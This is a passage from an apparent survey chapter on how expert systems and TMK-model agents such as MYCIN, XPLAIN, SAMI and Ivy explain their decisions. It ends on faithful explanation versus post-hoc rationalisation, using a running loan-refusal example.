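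The report divides explanations of a system's own decisions into three types. *Trace-based explanations* connect the data of the case to the decision. *Strategic explanations* give the reasons for the order in which the system works, and *knowledge justifications* give the reasons for the rules themselves. In a made-up example, a user asks why a medical program did not consider portal hypertension (high pressure in the vein that carries blood to the liver). The program replies that it had already ruled out circulatory diseases, which include portal hypertension, and that it does not consider special cases once it has ruled out the general case. A list of the rules that fired would not contain this answer. But the report acknowledges that the method covers only the kinds of task that researchers have analysed.

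### Why the rule exists

In 1975 Clancey wrote an essay about one of MYCIN's simplest rules, not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Clancey understood every word of the rule but not why it was correct. It is correct because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so nobody had included it.

Someone who knows the reason for the rule can also tell when to break it. If a child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline is the best treatment, the drug is worth giving even if it discolours the child's teeth. A program that has only the rule cannot make this exception, and its trace does not help the doctor make it.

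Not every rule needs such a long justification. Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules into four kinds:

- Identification rules classify something by its properties, as when the program identifies bacteria from their shape and staining.
- Causal rules connect a disease with its causes or effects, or a drug with the harm it can do.
- World-fact rules state common knowledge, for example that male patients are not pregnant.
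- Domain-fact rules follow from definitions, such as what counts as an adequate dose.

Most kinds of rule can be justified by citing the property, fact or definition behind them, but a causal rule depends on a process that the rule omits. Asking experts does not always help, because physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they did so with such delay and hesitation that Clancey doubted they had consciously reasoned that way.

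In *XPLAIN*, William Swartout (1983) observed that a programmer needs to know the reasons for what a program does, but the finished program can run without them, much as someone can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder does. The XPLAIN system therefore records these reasons while the program is being written. Its automatic programmer, the Writer, builds the advice program and keeps a record of how it did so.

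Swartout tested XPLAIN by rebuilding major parts of a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is toxic at doses not much higher than the useful one. Too much digitalis increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood also increase automaticity, so patients with either need a smaller dose. The older program could report that it had checked the calcium and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it could not explain what calcium had to do with digitalis.

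The Writer starts with a causal model of the medical facts and a set of "domain principles", which are general methods for treating patients. It builds this part of the program as follows:

1. It begins with the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals, including anticipating toxicity.
2. It looks for a principle that achieves this smaller goal. The one it finds applies to any drug: if a patient has some condition that causes the same dangerous change as too much of the drug, reduce the dose.
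3. It searches the causal model for such conditions and finds high calcium and low potassium.
4. It fills in the principle once for each condition, which gives two specific instructions for reducing the dose of digitalis.
5. It works out what to do with a patient who has both conditions. Two reductions are appropriate only if neither condition causes the other and their effects add up. The Writer checks this in the causal model, and then requires both reductions to be multiplications, so that the dose can never become negative.
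6. It continues dividing the goals until only basic operations remain, such as multiplying two numbers.

Swartout calls the record of these steps the refinement structure. It is a trace of how the program was derived. When the program requests the potassium level and the doctor asks why, XPLAIN looks up the current step in the refinement structure and finds the principle and the causal links behind it. It answers that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis has the same effect, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks why it needs the calcium level, the answer is shorter and refers back to potassium.

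XPLAIN can also record individual runs. In one example, a patient's calcium level was 13, above the limit of 11, so the program multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and recommended 0.20. The trace of this run contains the numbers, and the refinement structure contains the reason for reducing the dose, but neither contains a reason for the factor of 0.8. XPLAIN's causal model has no numerical weights, and the Writer prompts the developer for any it needs.

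The same would happen with the loan. A causal model of lending might include the fact that existing debt payments and a new loan both leave a borrower with less money each month, which can lead to missed instalments. A principle like the one for digitalis would produce the rule that refuses applicants with a high burden, and the program could explain why debt matters. But the developer would still have to type in 0.4. The developer would also need another principle to produce the rule about missed payments, because they are mainly a sign that a borrower is in difficulty, not a cause of it.

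Chandrasekaran's report lists four ways a piece of knowledge can get into a system, and each calls for a different justification. If the limit of 0.4 came from a regulation or the bank's lending policy, the program can only cite that authority. If the bank chose it by looking at past borrowers, the justification is their repayment record. If it came from a model of household budgets, the program could go through the calculation. The fourth way, inferring a rule from what would best explain the observations, suits medical diagnosis better than a credit limit. The trace looks the same in every case, so whoever enters the number has to record where it came from.

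Building a program this way can also expose mistakes. The older digitalis program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to the drug. While preparing the causal model, Swartout found that myxedema did not meet the requirements for being combined with the other such conditions. According to the medical literature, the disease slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation.

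Swartout at first shared the obvious objection that automatic programming is too difficult, and planned to write the refinement structures by hand. But the hardest part turned out to be representing the medical knowledge, which any explanation based on an understanding of the program would need anyway. That argument is plausible for a drug whose effects doctors understand well. A causal model would be much harder to build for a field where experts rely on associations they cannot explain. Swartout's own rebuilding was also incomplete, and still lacked, among other things, the model of how the body removes digitalis.

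Clancey later doubted that a recorded justification can establish that a rule is correct, because people can usually find reasons both for and against a rule, and these reasons change with the circumstances. Clancey suggested treating justifications as "design rationales" that record what was wrong with the previous version and how people had been using it. For the loan program, such a rationale might note that the bank lowered the limit from 0.45 to 0.4 after too many borrowers fell behind. Anyone who later wanted to change the limit could then examine and dispute that reason, though the note would not prove that 0.4 is right.

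### Which causes to mention

Once a program has access to reasons, it is hard to decide where an explanation should stop. Clancey's explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on to describe how the drug binds to bone, which molecules are involved and eventually the theory of chemical bonds. Adding strategy also makes the record longer. When a user asked how NEOMYCIN was deciding whether a patient had tuberculosis, its answer had eight steps, four of which repeated the same line about giving thorough consideration to recent findings.

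A full trace is, roughly, a causal history of the decision. The philosopher David Lewis argued that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which leaves open how much to give and which part. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. According to Miller, people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and usually pick out one or two causes from a very large number. They also want to know why one thing happened *instead of* another, even if they don't mention the alternative, which Miller calls the "foil".

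The simplest way to shorten a trace is to remove steps. Southwick describes several early attempts:

- **By certainty.** TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, treated rules with high certainty as common knowledge, and users could set a threshold for leaving them out.
- **By depth.** BLAH showed the reasoning tree down to a chosen level and omitted everything below it.
- **By difficulty.** Wallis and Shortliffe rated concepts by complexity and importance, so that the program could omit those a particular user would not understand.
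- **By audience.** XPLAIN labelled some steps as being of interest only to programmers and hid them from doctors.

Each of these can remove information the explanation needs. Every rule in the loan program is completely certain, so a filter based on certainty could leave the applicant with no explanation. Showing only the top level of the tree would produce "refused because of a high burden" and omit the income, the debts and the limit.

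XPLAIN's labels caused a subtler problem. Swartout had assumed that the checks the Writer makes when combining two reductions were mostly a matter for programmers, which is partly why XPLAIN could not explain them. But whether the effects of high calcium and low potassium are additive is a medical question, and a doctor might well disagree with the answer.

Another way to shorten an explanation is to make it more general. XPLAIN can explain several steps at once by stating that it reduces the dose for any finding that causes the same danger as too much digitalis, namely high calcium, low potassium or disease of the heart muscle. This is shorter than listing the three checks separately, and more informative because it includes the principle behind them.

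Clancey noticed that good explanations of medical rules often become more general before they become more detailed. One MYCIN rule connects a low white blood cell count with three kinds of bacteria. A physician might explain that a low count weakens the immune system, making the patient a "compromised host", and that such patients are vulnerable to bacteria normally found in the body. The explanation works because it connects an unfamiliar rule to a familiar idea about infection. Yet Clancey describes "compromised host" as a label for a causal pattern that nobody understood very well, and a student may be satisfied with the explanation without learning how the immune system failed.

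Simplification can also make an explanation false. For years medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this account, but it still works as a memory aid. Swartout proposed that XPLAIN could tell such "white lies" deliberately. An earlier digitalis program reduced the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a limit, and its successor used a sliding scale. A program could explain the fixed reduction first and correct it later. That may be a good way to teach, but a doctor who asked about a patient with slightly low potassium and heard only about the fixed reduction would expect the wrong dose.

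Using a contrast avoids some of these problems, because the foil determines which causes are relevant. The refused loan applicant could be asking any of several questions:

| Question | Answer | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | Debts took 50 per cent of your income. You had also missed three payments, which would have been enough for a refusal. | The trace and the rules it never tried |
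| Why did you refuse me but approve the other applicant? | Debts took 50 per cent of your income and 30 per cent of theirs, and you had missed three payments to their one. | Both applications and the rules |
| Why did you refuse me because of my debts instead of my missed payments? | The program tests debts first. | The trace and the strategy |
| Why is 50 per cent too much when 40 per cent is not? | The limit is 0.4. | The rationale for the limit, which nobody recorded |

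If the answer to the first question only contrasts the debts with the limit, it describes the run accurately but misleads by suggesting that paying off some debt would be enough. The answer therefore also has to include the missed payments, although they played no part in the decision.

Omissions are especially misleading in conversation, because people expect others to mention whatever is relevant. Southwick discusses work by Joshi and Webber on a student who asks whether they can drop a university course. If the answer is no, but the student could attend without taking the exam, a helpful adviser says so. If the adviser doesn't mention this option, the student assumes it doesn't exist.

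A program also has to guess the foil when the user does not state it. Southwick quotes the question "Where does the train leave from?", to which a commuter and a tourist need different answers. Letting the user ask a follow-up question may therefore work better than trying to give a perfect explanation the first time.

### What users made of the explanations

Swartout ran informal trials in the spring of 1979, before XPLAIN existed. Medical students and fellows used the older digitalis program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered in person. The transcripts contained questions about the program's methods and the reasons for its advice, but participants also had trouble understanding what the program asked them. One participant, asked whether a patient's renal function was stable, wondered whether "stable" included function that was abnormal but no longer changing. A trace, strategy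 or rationale would not have cleared that up, and XPLAIN did not address such questions either.

Hasling and colleagues report that users in trials of NEOMYCIN needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. This limits the value of such explanations for beginners, for whom the teaching project was intended.

*Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter in the 1984 volume on MYCIN, mentions a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations came out as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey measured what physicians said they wanted, not whether a particular explanation helped them.

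*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) later compared trace, justification and strategy explanations from a simulated expert system by testing them on practising auditors. Justifications did the most to make the auditors accept the system's conclusions. This supports Swartout's emphasis on reasons, although an explanation that makes people accept advice does not necessarily help them notice when it is wrong.

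*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) tested understanding as well as trust. It compared explanations of why a system did something, why it did not do something else, how it could be made to produce a given result, and what it would do in other circumstances. Participants given why explanations understood the system better than those given why-not explanations. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people always want a contrast, since a why-not explanation states the foil explicitly. One possible reason is that the experimenters chose the foil, whereas in Miller's account the person asking supplies it.

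## Reflecting on a trace with a model of one's own design

NEOMYCIN combined an explicit description of its strategy with a record of each run. Since the 1990s, Ashok Goel's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology has applied a similar idea to entire systems. The group's TMK models describe a system's tasks, methods and knowledge in a form that another program can search. A system with such a model and a trace of one run could explain a decision by giving the purpose of each step as well as the rule it applied. However, most of the group's published tests used the model without a trace.

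### The three parts of a TMK model

A *task* is something the system has to accomplish. The model lists the information the task takes as input and the output it should produce. *Enhanced Question-Answering for Skill-based learning using Knowledge-based AI and Generative AI* (2025) adds the conditions that must hold before the task starts ("givens") and those that must hold once it is complete ("makes").

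Sushri and colleagues describe a *method*, the procedure for a task, as a deterministic finite state machine, which consists of states and the transitions between them. "Deterministic" means the machine has only one possible next state in any situation. A state can call a smaller task, which has its own method, so the model forms a hierarchy. The tasks at the bottom are ones the system can do directly.

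*Knowledge* consists of the concepts and relations that the tasks and methods refer to, including the logical conditions on the transitions.

A model's usefulness depends on how precisely it is written. Dass, Bowlin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation*, give an example from Ivy, a coaching system for an online AI course. Among other skills, Ivy teaches how to solve a river-crossing puzzle with guards and prisoners. In its newer model, the method for returning a guard to the other bank has states for embarking, crossing and disembarking. Each transition requires the current and next configurations to be safe; otherwise the method ends in a failure state. The older model only loosely described moving a guard back while keeping everyone safe. A language model could turn that description into a fluent explanation, but the description didn't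 specify which moves were allowed at each point.

The loan program is small enough to write out:

```
TASK decide the application
  input:   income, debt payments, missed payments
  output:  approve or refuse
  METHOD "screen in order"
    start             -> check the debts
    if refuse         -> finish
    if no objection   -> check the payment history
    if refuse         -> finish
    if no objection   -> approve (R5), then finish

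TASK check the debts
  input:   income, debt payments
  output:  refuse or no objection
  METHOD "debt test"
    start             -> rate the burden (R1)
    then              -> apply the debt rule (R3), then finish

TASK check the payment history
  input:   missed payments
  output:  refuse or no objection
  METHOD "history test"
    start             -> rate the history (R2)
    then              -> apply the history rule (R4), then finish

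KNOWLEDGE
  the burden is high if debt payments / income > 0.4
  the history is poor if missed payments >= 2
```

Rating the burden and applying the debt rule are also tasks, but the program does each directly with a single rule, so they need no method. A fuller model would also have failure states, such as one for an application with no income figure.

To annotate the trace, we replace the goal *g*ᵢ of each step with a task *t*ᵢ from the model, and add *c*ᵢ, the method that called this task:

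*e*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ, *θ*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ)

The program also logs when it starts and finishes the larger tasks. For the refused applicant, the result is:

| Entry | Task | Called by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decide the application | the bank's request | starts "screen in order" |
| 2 | check the debts | screen in order | starts "debt test" |
| 3 | rate the burden | debt test | R1: 1,500 / 3,000 = 0.5, so high burden |
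| 4 | apply the debt rule | debt test | R3: high burden, so refuse |
| 5 | check the debts | screen in order | ends with "refuse" |
| 6 | decide the application | the bank's request | ends with "refuse" |

Entries 3 and 4 are the original two-row trace. The others show where the program was in its methods when it applied those rules.

Raja and Goel, in *Introspective Self-Explanation in Analytical Agents*, explain how to read such a record. The task is what the agent is doing, the method is how it does it, and the higher-level task is why. At entry 3, the program was using R1 to rate the burden. It did this to check the debts, and it checked the debts to decide the application. MYCIN's WHY command also moved up a goal tree, but it printed rules, whereas the answers here are named purposes.

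The model also helps explain why the program ignored the missed payments, which the two-row trace could not do. Under "screen in order", the program checks the payment history only if the debt check does not end in a refusal, and entry 5 shows that it did. This explanation needs both the model and the trace, but neither gives the reason for the order of the checks or for the limit of 0.4.

Raja and Goel were designing an assistant for intelligence analysts, whose reports go to people with very different needs. They objected that an ordinary audit trail is complete but offers only one level of detail, which is too fine for most readers. They expected analysts to want everything, down to the raw data, and senior officials elsewhere to want much less. A hierarchy of tasks can serve both because the program can stop explaining at any level. A bank manager might need only entry 5, while an auditor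 would want all six.

### Recording a run or simulating it

An annotated trace is correct only if its labels match what the program did. To make them match, Raja and Goel proposed having the model run the program. They planned a component called Meta-STAB to explain STAB, a program that looks for patterns of criminal activity in a stream of events from news stories. Meta-STAB would work through the tasks and methods in its model and call STAB's code for the lowest-level tasks. Because it would start every step itself, it could log each one under the right task and method. The paper does not report a working version.

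In the group's later systems, the model is a separate description that developers write by hand. One can still get something that looks like an annotated trace by giving the model the applicant's data and following the transitions. Sushri and colleagues' instance hypothesis, in which the agent constructs the trace by "processing through the TMK model", could mean exactly this. But the result is derived from the model, and it matches the program's trace only if the model matches the program.

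Suppose the programmer moves R2 and R4 to the front, so that our applicant's refusal is now based on the missed payments, but forgets to update the model. Under the old model, the applicant is still refused because of the debts. Comparing the model's decision with the program's would not reveal the mistake, since both are refusals.

### The stored trace in Interactive Kritik

One of the group's early systems did keep a trace. *Explanatory Interface in Interactive Design Environments* (Goel, Gómez de Silva Garza and colleagues, 1996) describes Interactive Kritik, an interface that explains the work of a design program called Kritik3. A user specifies what a device should do, such as producing light of a certain intensity, and Kritik3 looks for a structure that does it.

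Kritik3 creates designs by altering old ones. Its main method has four subtasks: elaborating the problem, retrieving a similar design from memory, adapting it, and storing the result. Adaptation has its own method, in which the program compares what the old design does with what the user wants, diagnoses which faults could account for the difference, and makes repairs. The interface displays the state of the reasoning before and after each subtask, and the task and method the subtask belongs to.

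The group called such a stored record of how Kritik3 solved a design problem a meta-case. The ordinary cases in the program's memory are old designs. If a user asks why Kritik3 retrieved a particular design, the interface can find the answer in the meta-case, which contains the search request the program prepared, the branches of memory it followed, and the matches it made. The explanation therefore comes from the search that took place, and would still be available if somebody later added a better match to the memory.

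A record of the reasoning behind a design does not show that the design is good, so Interactive Kritik had a second kind of model, which described how each device works. For a lighting circuit, this model connected the battery, switch and bulb to the light they produce. The loan trace similarly shows how the bank reached its refusal but provides no evidence that the applicant would have failed to repay.

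The 1996 paper compares this approach with BOGART, a design system based on Carbonell's derivational analogy. BOGART gave designers a record of its goals, its operators and the heuristics it used to choose between them. Goel and colleagues considered this record too low-level for designers, particularly beginners, and hypothesised that tasks and methods were the right level. They had not tested this hypothesis on users and acknowledged that Interactive Kritik still needed a formal evaluation.

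### Answering from the model alone

The group's systems from the 2020s started again with general questions. AskJill, the question-answering agent in Skillsync, had definitions of 41 terms and a hierarchy of ten user tasks. In a 2021 trial, seven users asked it 219 questions, and Goel and colleagues judged 200 of the answers correct. Ten of the 19 failures were on subjects AskJill did not cover, such as the weather. Another eight involved terms that had since disappeared from Skillsync's interface, which shows how quickly a description can become outdated while people are still developing the system.

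AskJill could not explain specific instances of Skillsync's reasoning. Goel and colleagues suggested that a future version might keep a derivational trace and go back through it to give such explanations.

SAMI, the agent that introduces online students to one another, got its first explainer soon afterwards. In *Self-Explanation in Social AI Agents*, Basappa, Tekman and colleagues (2025) built a TMK model by hand from SAMI's code and translated its logical expressions into short English descriptions. When a student asks a question, ChatGPT first determines which parts of the model the question concerns. A similarity search then fetches the most relevant descriptions, and ChatGPT writes the answer. If the search finds a relevant method, the prompts take ChatGPT through the method's steps one at a time.

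SAMI's developers asked this explainer 66 questions, most of them adapted from published question banks. They rated 49 answers correct, 37 of which were also complete. Six of the nine incorrect answers were about SAMI's output. Basappa and colleagues attribute these errors to the model, which did not specify any output because SAMI has no fixed one.

One of the questions was "Why am I matched with a particular student?" It is worded like an instance question but doesn't identify the student. The explainer also had no data on any match, so it could only answer in general terms that SAMI matches students who have things in common. Basappa and colleagues write that to answer "Why was I matched/not matched with student X?", the system might need the derivational trace of that decision as well as the details SAMI had extracted from the student's posts.

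### What the VERA study tested

The study that proposed the instance hypothesis used much the same technique. VERA's core developers built a TMK model by hand from the software's documentation. When a user asks a question, GPT-3.5 Turbo classifies it, a similarity search retrieves the four most relevant documents from the model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo writes and refines an answer. For a question about how best to use VERA's output, the search retrieved descriptions of the explanation module, ecology models, "what if" experiments and users.

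Sushri and colleagues adapted the 66 questions from the SAMI study. The developer of the explanation module rated every answer high, medium or low for recall (how much of the relevant information it included), precision (how much of the answer addressed the question) and accuracy. Of the 198 ratings, 197 were high, and one answer received a medium for precision. Another researcher reviewed some of the ratings. No users of VERA took part, and Sushri and colleagues acknowledge that the developers' familiarity with the system may have biased the questions and the ratings.

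These results support the hypothesis about general questions, but the study did not test the instance hypothesis. Sushri and colleagues describe the questions as "high-level, non-context-dependent". Their published prompt gives the language model VERA's concepts, tasks and methods, but has no place for the ecosystem a student has modelled, the settings the student chose, or a record of the simulation. The paper states that the TMK model lets the explanation module monitor VERA's current state, but the pipeline it describes receives only the question and documents from the TMK model. The paper gives no example of a derivational trace.

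A few of the questions seem to be exceptions. "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" is an instance question, and the answer was rated high on all three measures. But without a record of the simulation, the answer could only describe how VERA's simulations produce outputs in general. It could still earn high ratings if the rater compared it with the information available in the model. The bank's general answer about high burdens and poor payment histories would also rate well by that comparison, although our applicant could not learn from it which of the two led to the refusal.

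### Episodic SAMI and the problem of changing data

SAMI was the first of these newer agents to use information about individual people in its explanations. In the 2025 workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues, Preston de Miranda and colleagues describe a version with two separate parts.

Somebody starts the matching part by hand a few weeks into each semester. A script extracts details from the students' forum posts and stores them in a knowledge graph, in which students, hobbies and time zones are nodes. A link labelled "interested_in", for example, connects a student to a hobby. A matchmaking algorithm then uses this graph to pair students.

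The explanation part deals with questions that students post later:

1. It determines whether the question is static or dynamic, and passes static questions to the older TMK explainer.
2. For a dynamic question, it replaces any names with placeholders to protect privacy.
3. GPT-4o-mini sorts the question into one of four intents. "Personal" questions are about the student's own attributes, "Relational" ones about the student's matches or relationships, "Other_matches" about unnamed students they have matched or could match with, and "Private" about other students' information.
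4. The system queries the knowledge graph for the information that this intent requires, such as the interests that two students share.
5. GPT-4o-mini turns the results into an answer.

The researchers tested this with 25 questions, using a graph they had built from their own team's posts. They rated all 25 answers as correct and complete. A complete answer had to include every reason, so if two students matched because of two things, it had to name both.

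Preston de Miranda and colleagues define an episode by its derivational trace, but the explainer they describe does not read one. The knowledge graph stores the data that went into the matching. The paper mentions no record of how the algorithm compared the students, which shared attributes counted, or which candidates it passed over. When a student asks why SAMI matched them with someone, the system looks up what the two have in common at that moment and presents this as the reason.

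The answer is still right if the algorithm counts every shared attribute and nobody has edited the graph, because the list of shared attributes is then the explanation. But if the algorithm looked at location first and stopped there, a shared hobby played no part, like the missed payments in the loan refusal. One of the paper's example questions is whether SAMI would have matched a student differently if they had said they liked reading. That depends on what the algorithm would have done with the extra information, so shared interests alone cannot settle it.

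The graph also changes. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) reports that students frequently asked for changes to SAMI's data during its ten semesters of use. In one example, a student moves from Chicago to Seattle and wants SAMI to update their location. Suppose SAMI had matched this student with somebody because they both lived in Chicago. If the student asks about the match after the update, the query will no longer find a shared city. It may find that they both like hiking, and SAMI would then give that as the reason for the match.

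The loan example shows how misleading this can be. A week after the refusal, the applicant pays off part of the debt, and the monthly payments fall from 1,500 to 900. The applicant then asks why the bank refused the loan. A system that applies the rules to the current data finds that the debt ratio, now 0.3, is below the limit but that three missed payments are too many, so it gives the missed payments as the reason. The figures are correct and the rule is real, but the program never tried that rule when it refused the loan.

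Storing the data as it was at the time would prevent this. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a robot controller that saves snapshots of its decision structure and the values of its variables while it runs. When somebody asks about an earlier action, the system can reconstruct the circumstances in which the robot took it. For the loan program, a snapshot of the application and the rules in force would be enough, because anyone could redo the two steps from it. SAMI would need a copy of the graph from the day of the matching and the version of the algorithm that ran on it.

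### Explaining a correction

Kim and colleagues used the TMK model for a different purpose, to find out which of SAMI's tasks had gone wrong. A short account of the same work in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who writes that they are an AI researcher in Atlanta but were born in Seoul. SAMI stores Seoul as their current location, and the student replies that they are in Atlanta.

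The system extracts the place names from the reply and compares the reply with the descriptions of SAMI's tasks in the TMK model. It selects the closest match, the task of extracting details from posts. It then retrieves the student's stored data and original post, which ChatGPT uses to classify the error. The system looks up a repair function for the task and changes the location to Atlanta. Finally, it sends the student a step-by-step explanation that SAMI traced the problem to the extraction step, had misinterpreted "Seoul" in the original post, and has corrected the entry.

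This comes closer to reading a trace than the 2025 version did, because the system has the original post (the input) and the stored location (an intermediate state). But it has no record of the extraction, so it infers which task failed from the wording of the complaint. If a bank did this, an applicant who complained about how it treated their missed payments would probably hear that the problem lay in checking the payment history, a task the program never started.

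Kim and colleagues tested the system on 20 cases, five for each of four types. In the first three, SAMI had invented a detail, missed one or misinterpreted one. In the fourth, the student's circumstances had changed. A case could earn a point for localisation (identifying the right task and type of error), another for revising the data as intended, and a third for explaining the revision correctly and completely. The average scores were:

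| Type of case | Localisation | Revision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Missed detail | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Misinterpreted detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Changed circumstances | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All 20 cases | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Localisation therefore failed in five cases, yet all five explanations received full marks. This is possible because Kim and colleagues scored the stages independently, and the explanation only had to describe the *revision* correctly. "I removed New York from your profile" can be true even if the system has misjudged how New York got there. Two of the five revisions also failed, but an explanation could presumably still be correct if it reported the failure.

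However, SAMI's message also contains a diagnosis. Kim and colleagues define a correct explanation as "nothing but the truth", and a message with a wrong diagnosis does not meet that standard. They do not explain how they scored such messages. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the system can describe the changes it makes, but much weaker evidence that it can explain its original mistakes.

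For the three types of error, they took real student data and inserted the mistakes themselves. In one case they added New York as the location of a student who had never mentioned it, and the system earned its localisation point by attributing the entry to the extraction task, although no extraction had produced it. Inserting mistakes is a reasonable way to imitate errors that SAMI had made in earlier semesters, but it cannot show whether the explanations match what happened, because the events they describe did not take place. All 20 cases also belonged to the same task, so a system that always named extraction would have been right about the task every time.

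Kim and colleagues attribute most of the localisation failures to the short messages they used as feedback, such as "It's ML for Trading". In a preliminary analysis with more detailed messages, the system succeeded in all 20 cases. Real students may not write such detailed messages, though, and the researchers chose short ones to imitate how students usually respond.

### Deployments in 2026

Kim and colleagues planned to introduce the correction system in spring 2026, in a course with more than 500 students. *Generalizing a Highly Configurable Analytics Pipeline to Replicate and Support Educational Research* (2026) describes data from SAMI's use between autumn 2023 and autumn 2024. Students who used SAMI reported a stronger sense of belonging than those who did not. This difference provides little evidence about SAMI's explanations, and students who choose to use such a service may already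 differ from the others.

TMK models have spread further through Ivy. Basappa and colleagues had complained that building a model by hand takes a long time and that developers may have to revise it whenever the code changes. *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (2026) reports a method in which a language model helps build TMK models from teaching materials. The method allowed Ivy to cover a whole course for the first time, and 115 learners used Ivy in spring 2026. Research on whether its explanations improve their learning was still under way.

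Ivy's models describe the skills that the course teaches, so its explanations cover how to solve a type of problem rather than how Ivy made its own decisions. Dass and colleagues tested the more precise version of these models on 20 questions. Members of the Ivy team rated the answers and found that the models improved the structure of the explanations, especially how they broke a problem into parts.

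*From Explanation to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a TMK model contains only the correct procedure, so Ivy cannot use it to tell one kind of student error from another. A model of a system's own design has a similar weakness when the system malfunctions. Suppose a bug makes the loan program read our applicant's yearly income, 36,000, as the monthly figure. The debt ratio comes out at about 0.04, so the application passes the debt check, and the program then refuses the loan because of the missed payments. Following the model, which describes how the program is supposed to work, still leads to a refusal because of the debts. The bank could discover the error only from a trace that includes the values, which would show R1 with a monthly income of 36,000.

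## Faithful explanation and post-hoc rationalisation

If a bug makes the loan program read our applicant's yearly income as a monthly figure, the missed payments become the real reason for the refusal. But the applicant knows that debts take half their income, so they would much more readily believe the false explanation that the bank refused because of the debts.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. The answer about the missed payments is faithful but not very plausible, and the answer about the debts is plausible but not faithful.

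Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes explanations. Its developers train this component on human-written explanations, so it learns to produce what a person might have written. Nothing in the training ensures that the text matches how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes that it shows how the model reasoned.

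### Why faithfulness is hard to test

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people whether an explanation seems faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether people perform better at a task when they see the explanations. A system could highlight random content words in a text whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. By this standard, Ye and Johnson were measuring plausibility when they found that auditors accepted advice more readily if it came with justifications.

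Other tests compare explanations with the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests depend on assumptions that researchers rarely state, and the loan program violates two of them.

Two models can make the same predictions but reason differently. Reversing the order of the loan program's checks, for example, changes the correct explanation of our applicant's refusal without changing any decision. This contradicts the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for models with the same predictions would be unfaithful.

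Another assumption is that if a model makes similar decisions about similar inputs, its reasoning about them is also similar. Take two applicants who each earn 3,000 a month and have missed three payments. One pays 1,230 a month on debts, a ratio of 0.41, and the other pays 1,170, a ratio of 0.39. The program refuses both, but it refuses the first because of the debts and the second because of the missed payments.

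Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them. The loan program shows that inputs and decisions alone cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful.

They also doubt that strict faithfulness is achievable for neural networks, because an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and will be wrong for some inputs. They propose measuring *how* faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. An explanation of a five-rule program can be strictly faithful, but measuring the degree of faithfulness may be more realistic for a system that takes thousands of steps and logs only some of them.

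### What makes an explanation a rationalisation

A post-hoc rationalisation is an explanation that a person or program composes after a decision to make the decision look reasonable, without checking what produced it. The failure to check matters more than the timing. MYCIN answered many questions after a consultation had ended, but its explanations were not rationalisations, because it looked up the answers in its history tree.

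Suppose a bank officer has the original applicant's form and the refusal but not the trace. The officer notices the three missed payments and writes a letter saying the bank refused the loan because of a poor payment history. This is a rationalisation, and it is false. If the officer had noticed the debts instead, the letter would have given the right reason, but only by luck. The officer would have written the same letter even if the program had tested the missed payments first. An explanation that comes from the trace would have changed with the process.

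### How well people report their own reasons

Much of the concern about rationalisation comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found that they favoured the right-hand side.

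In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

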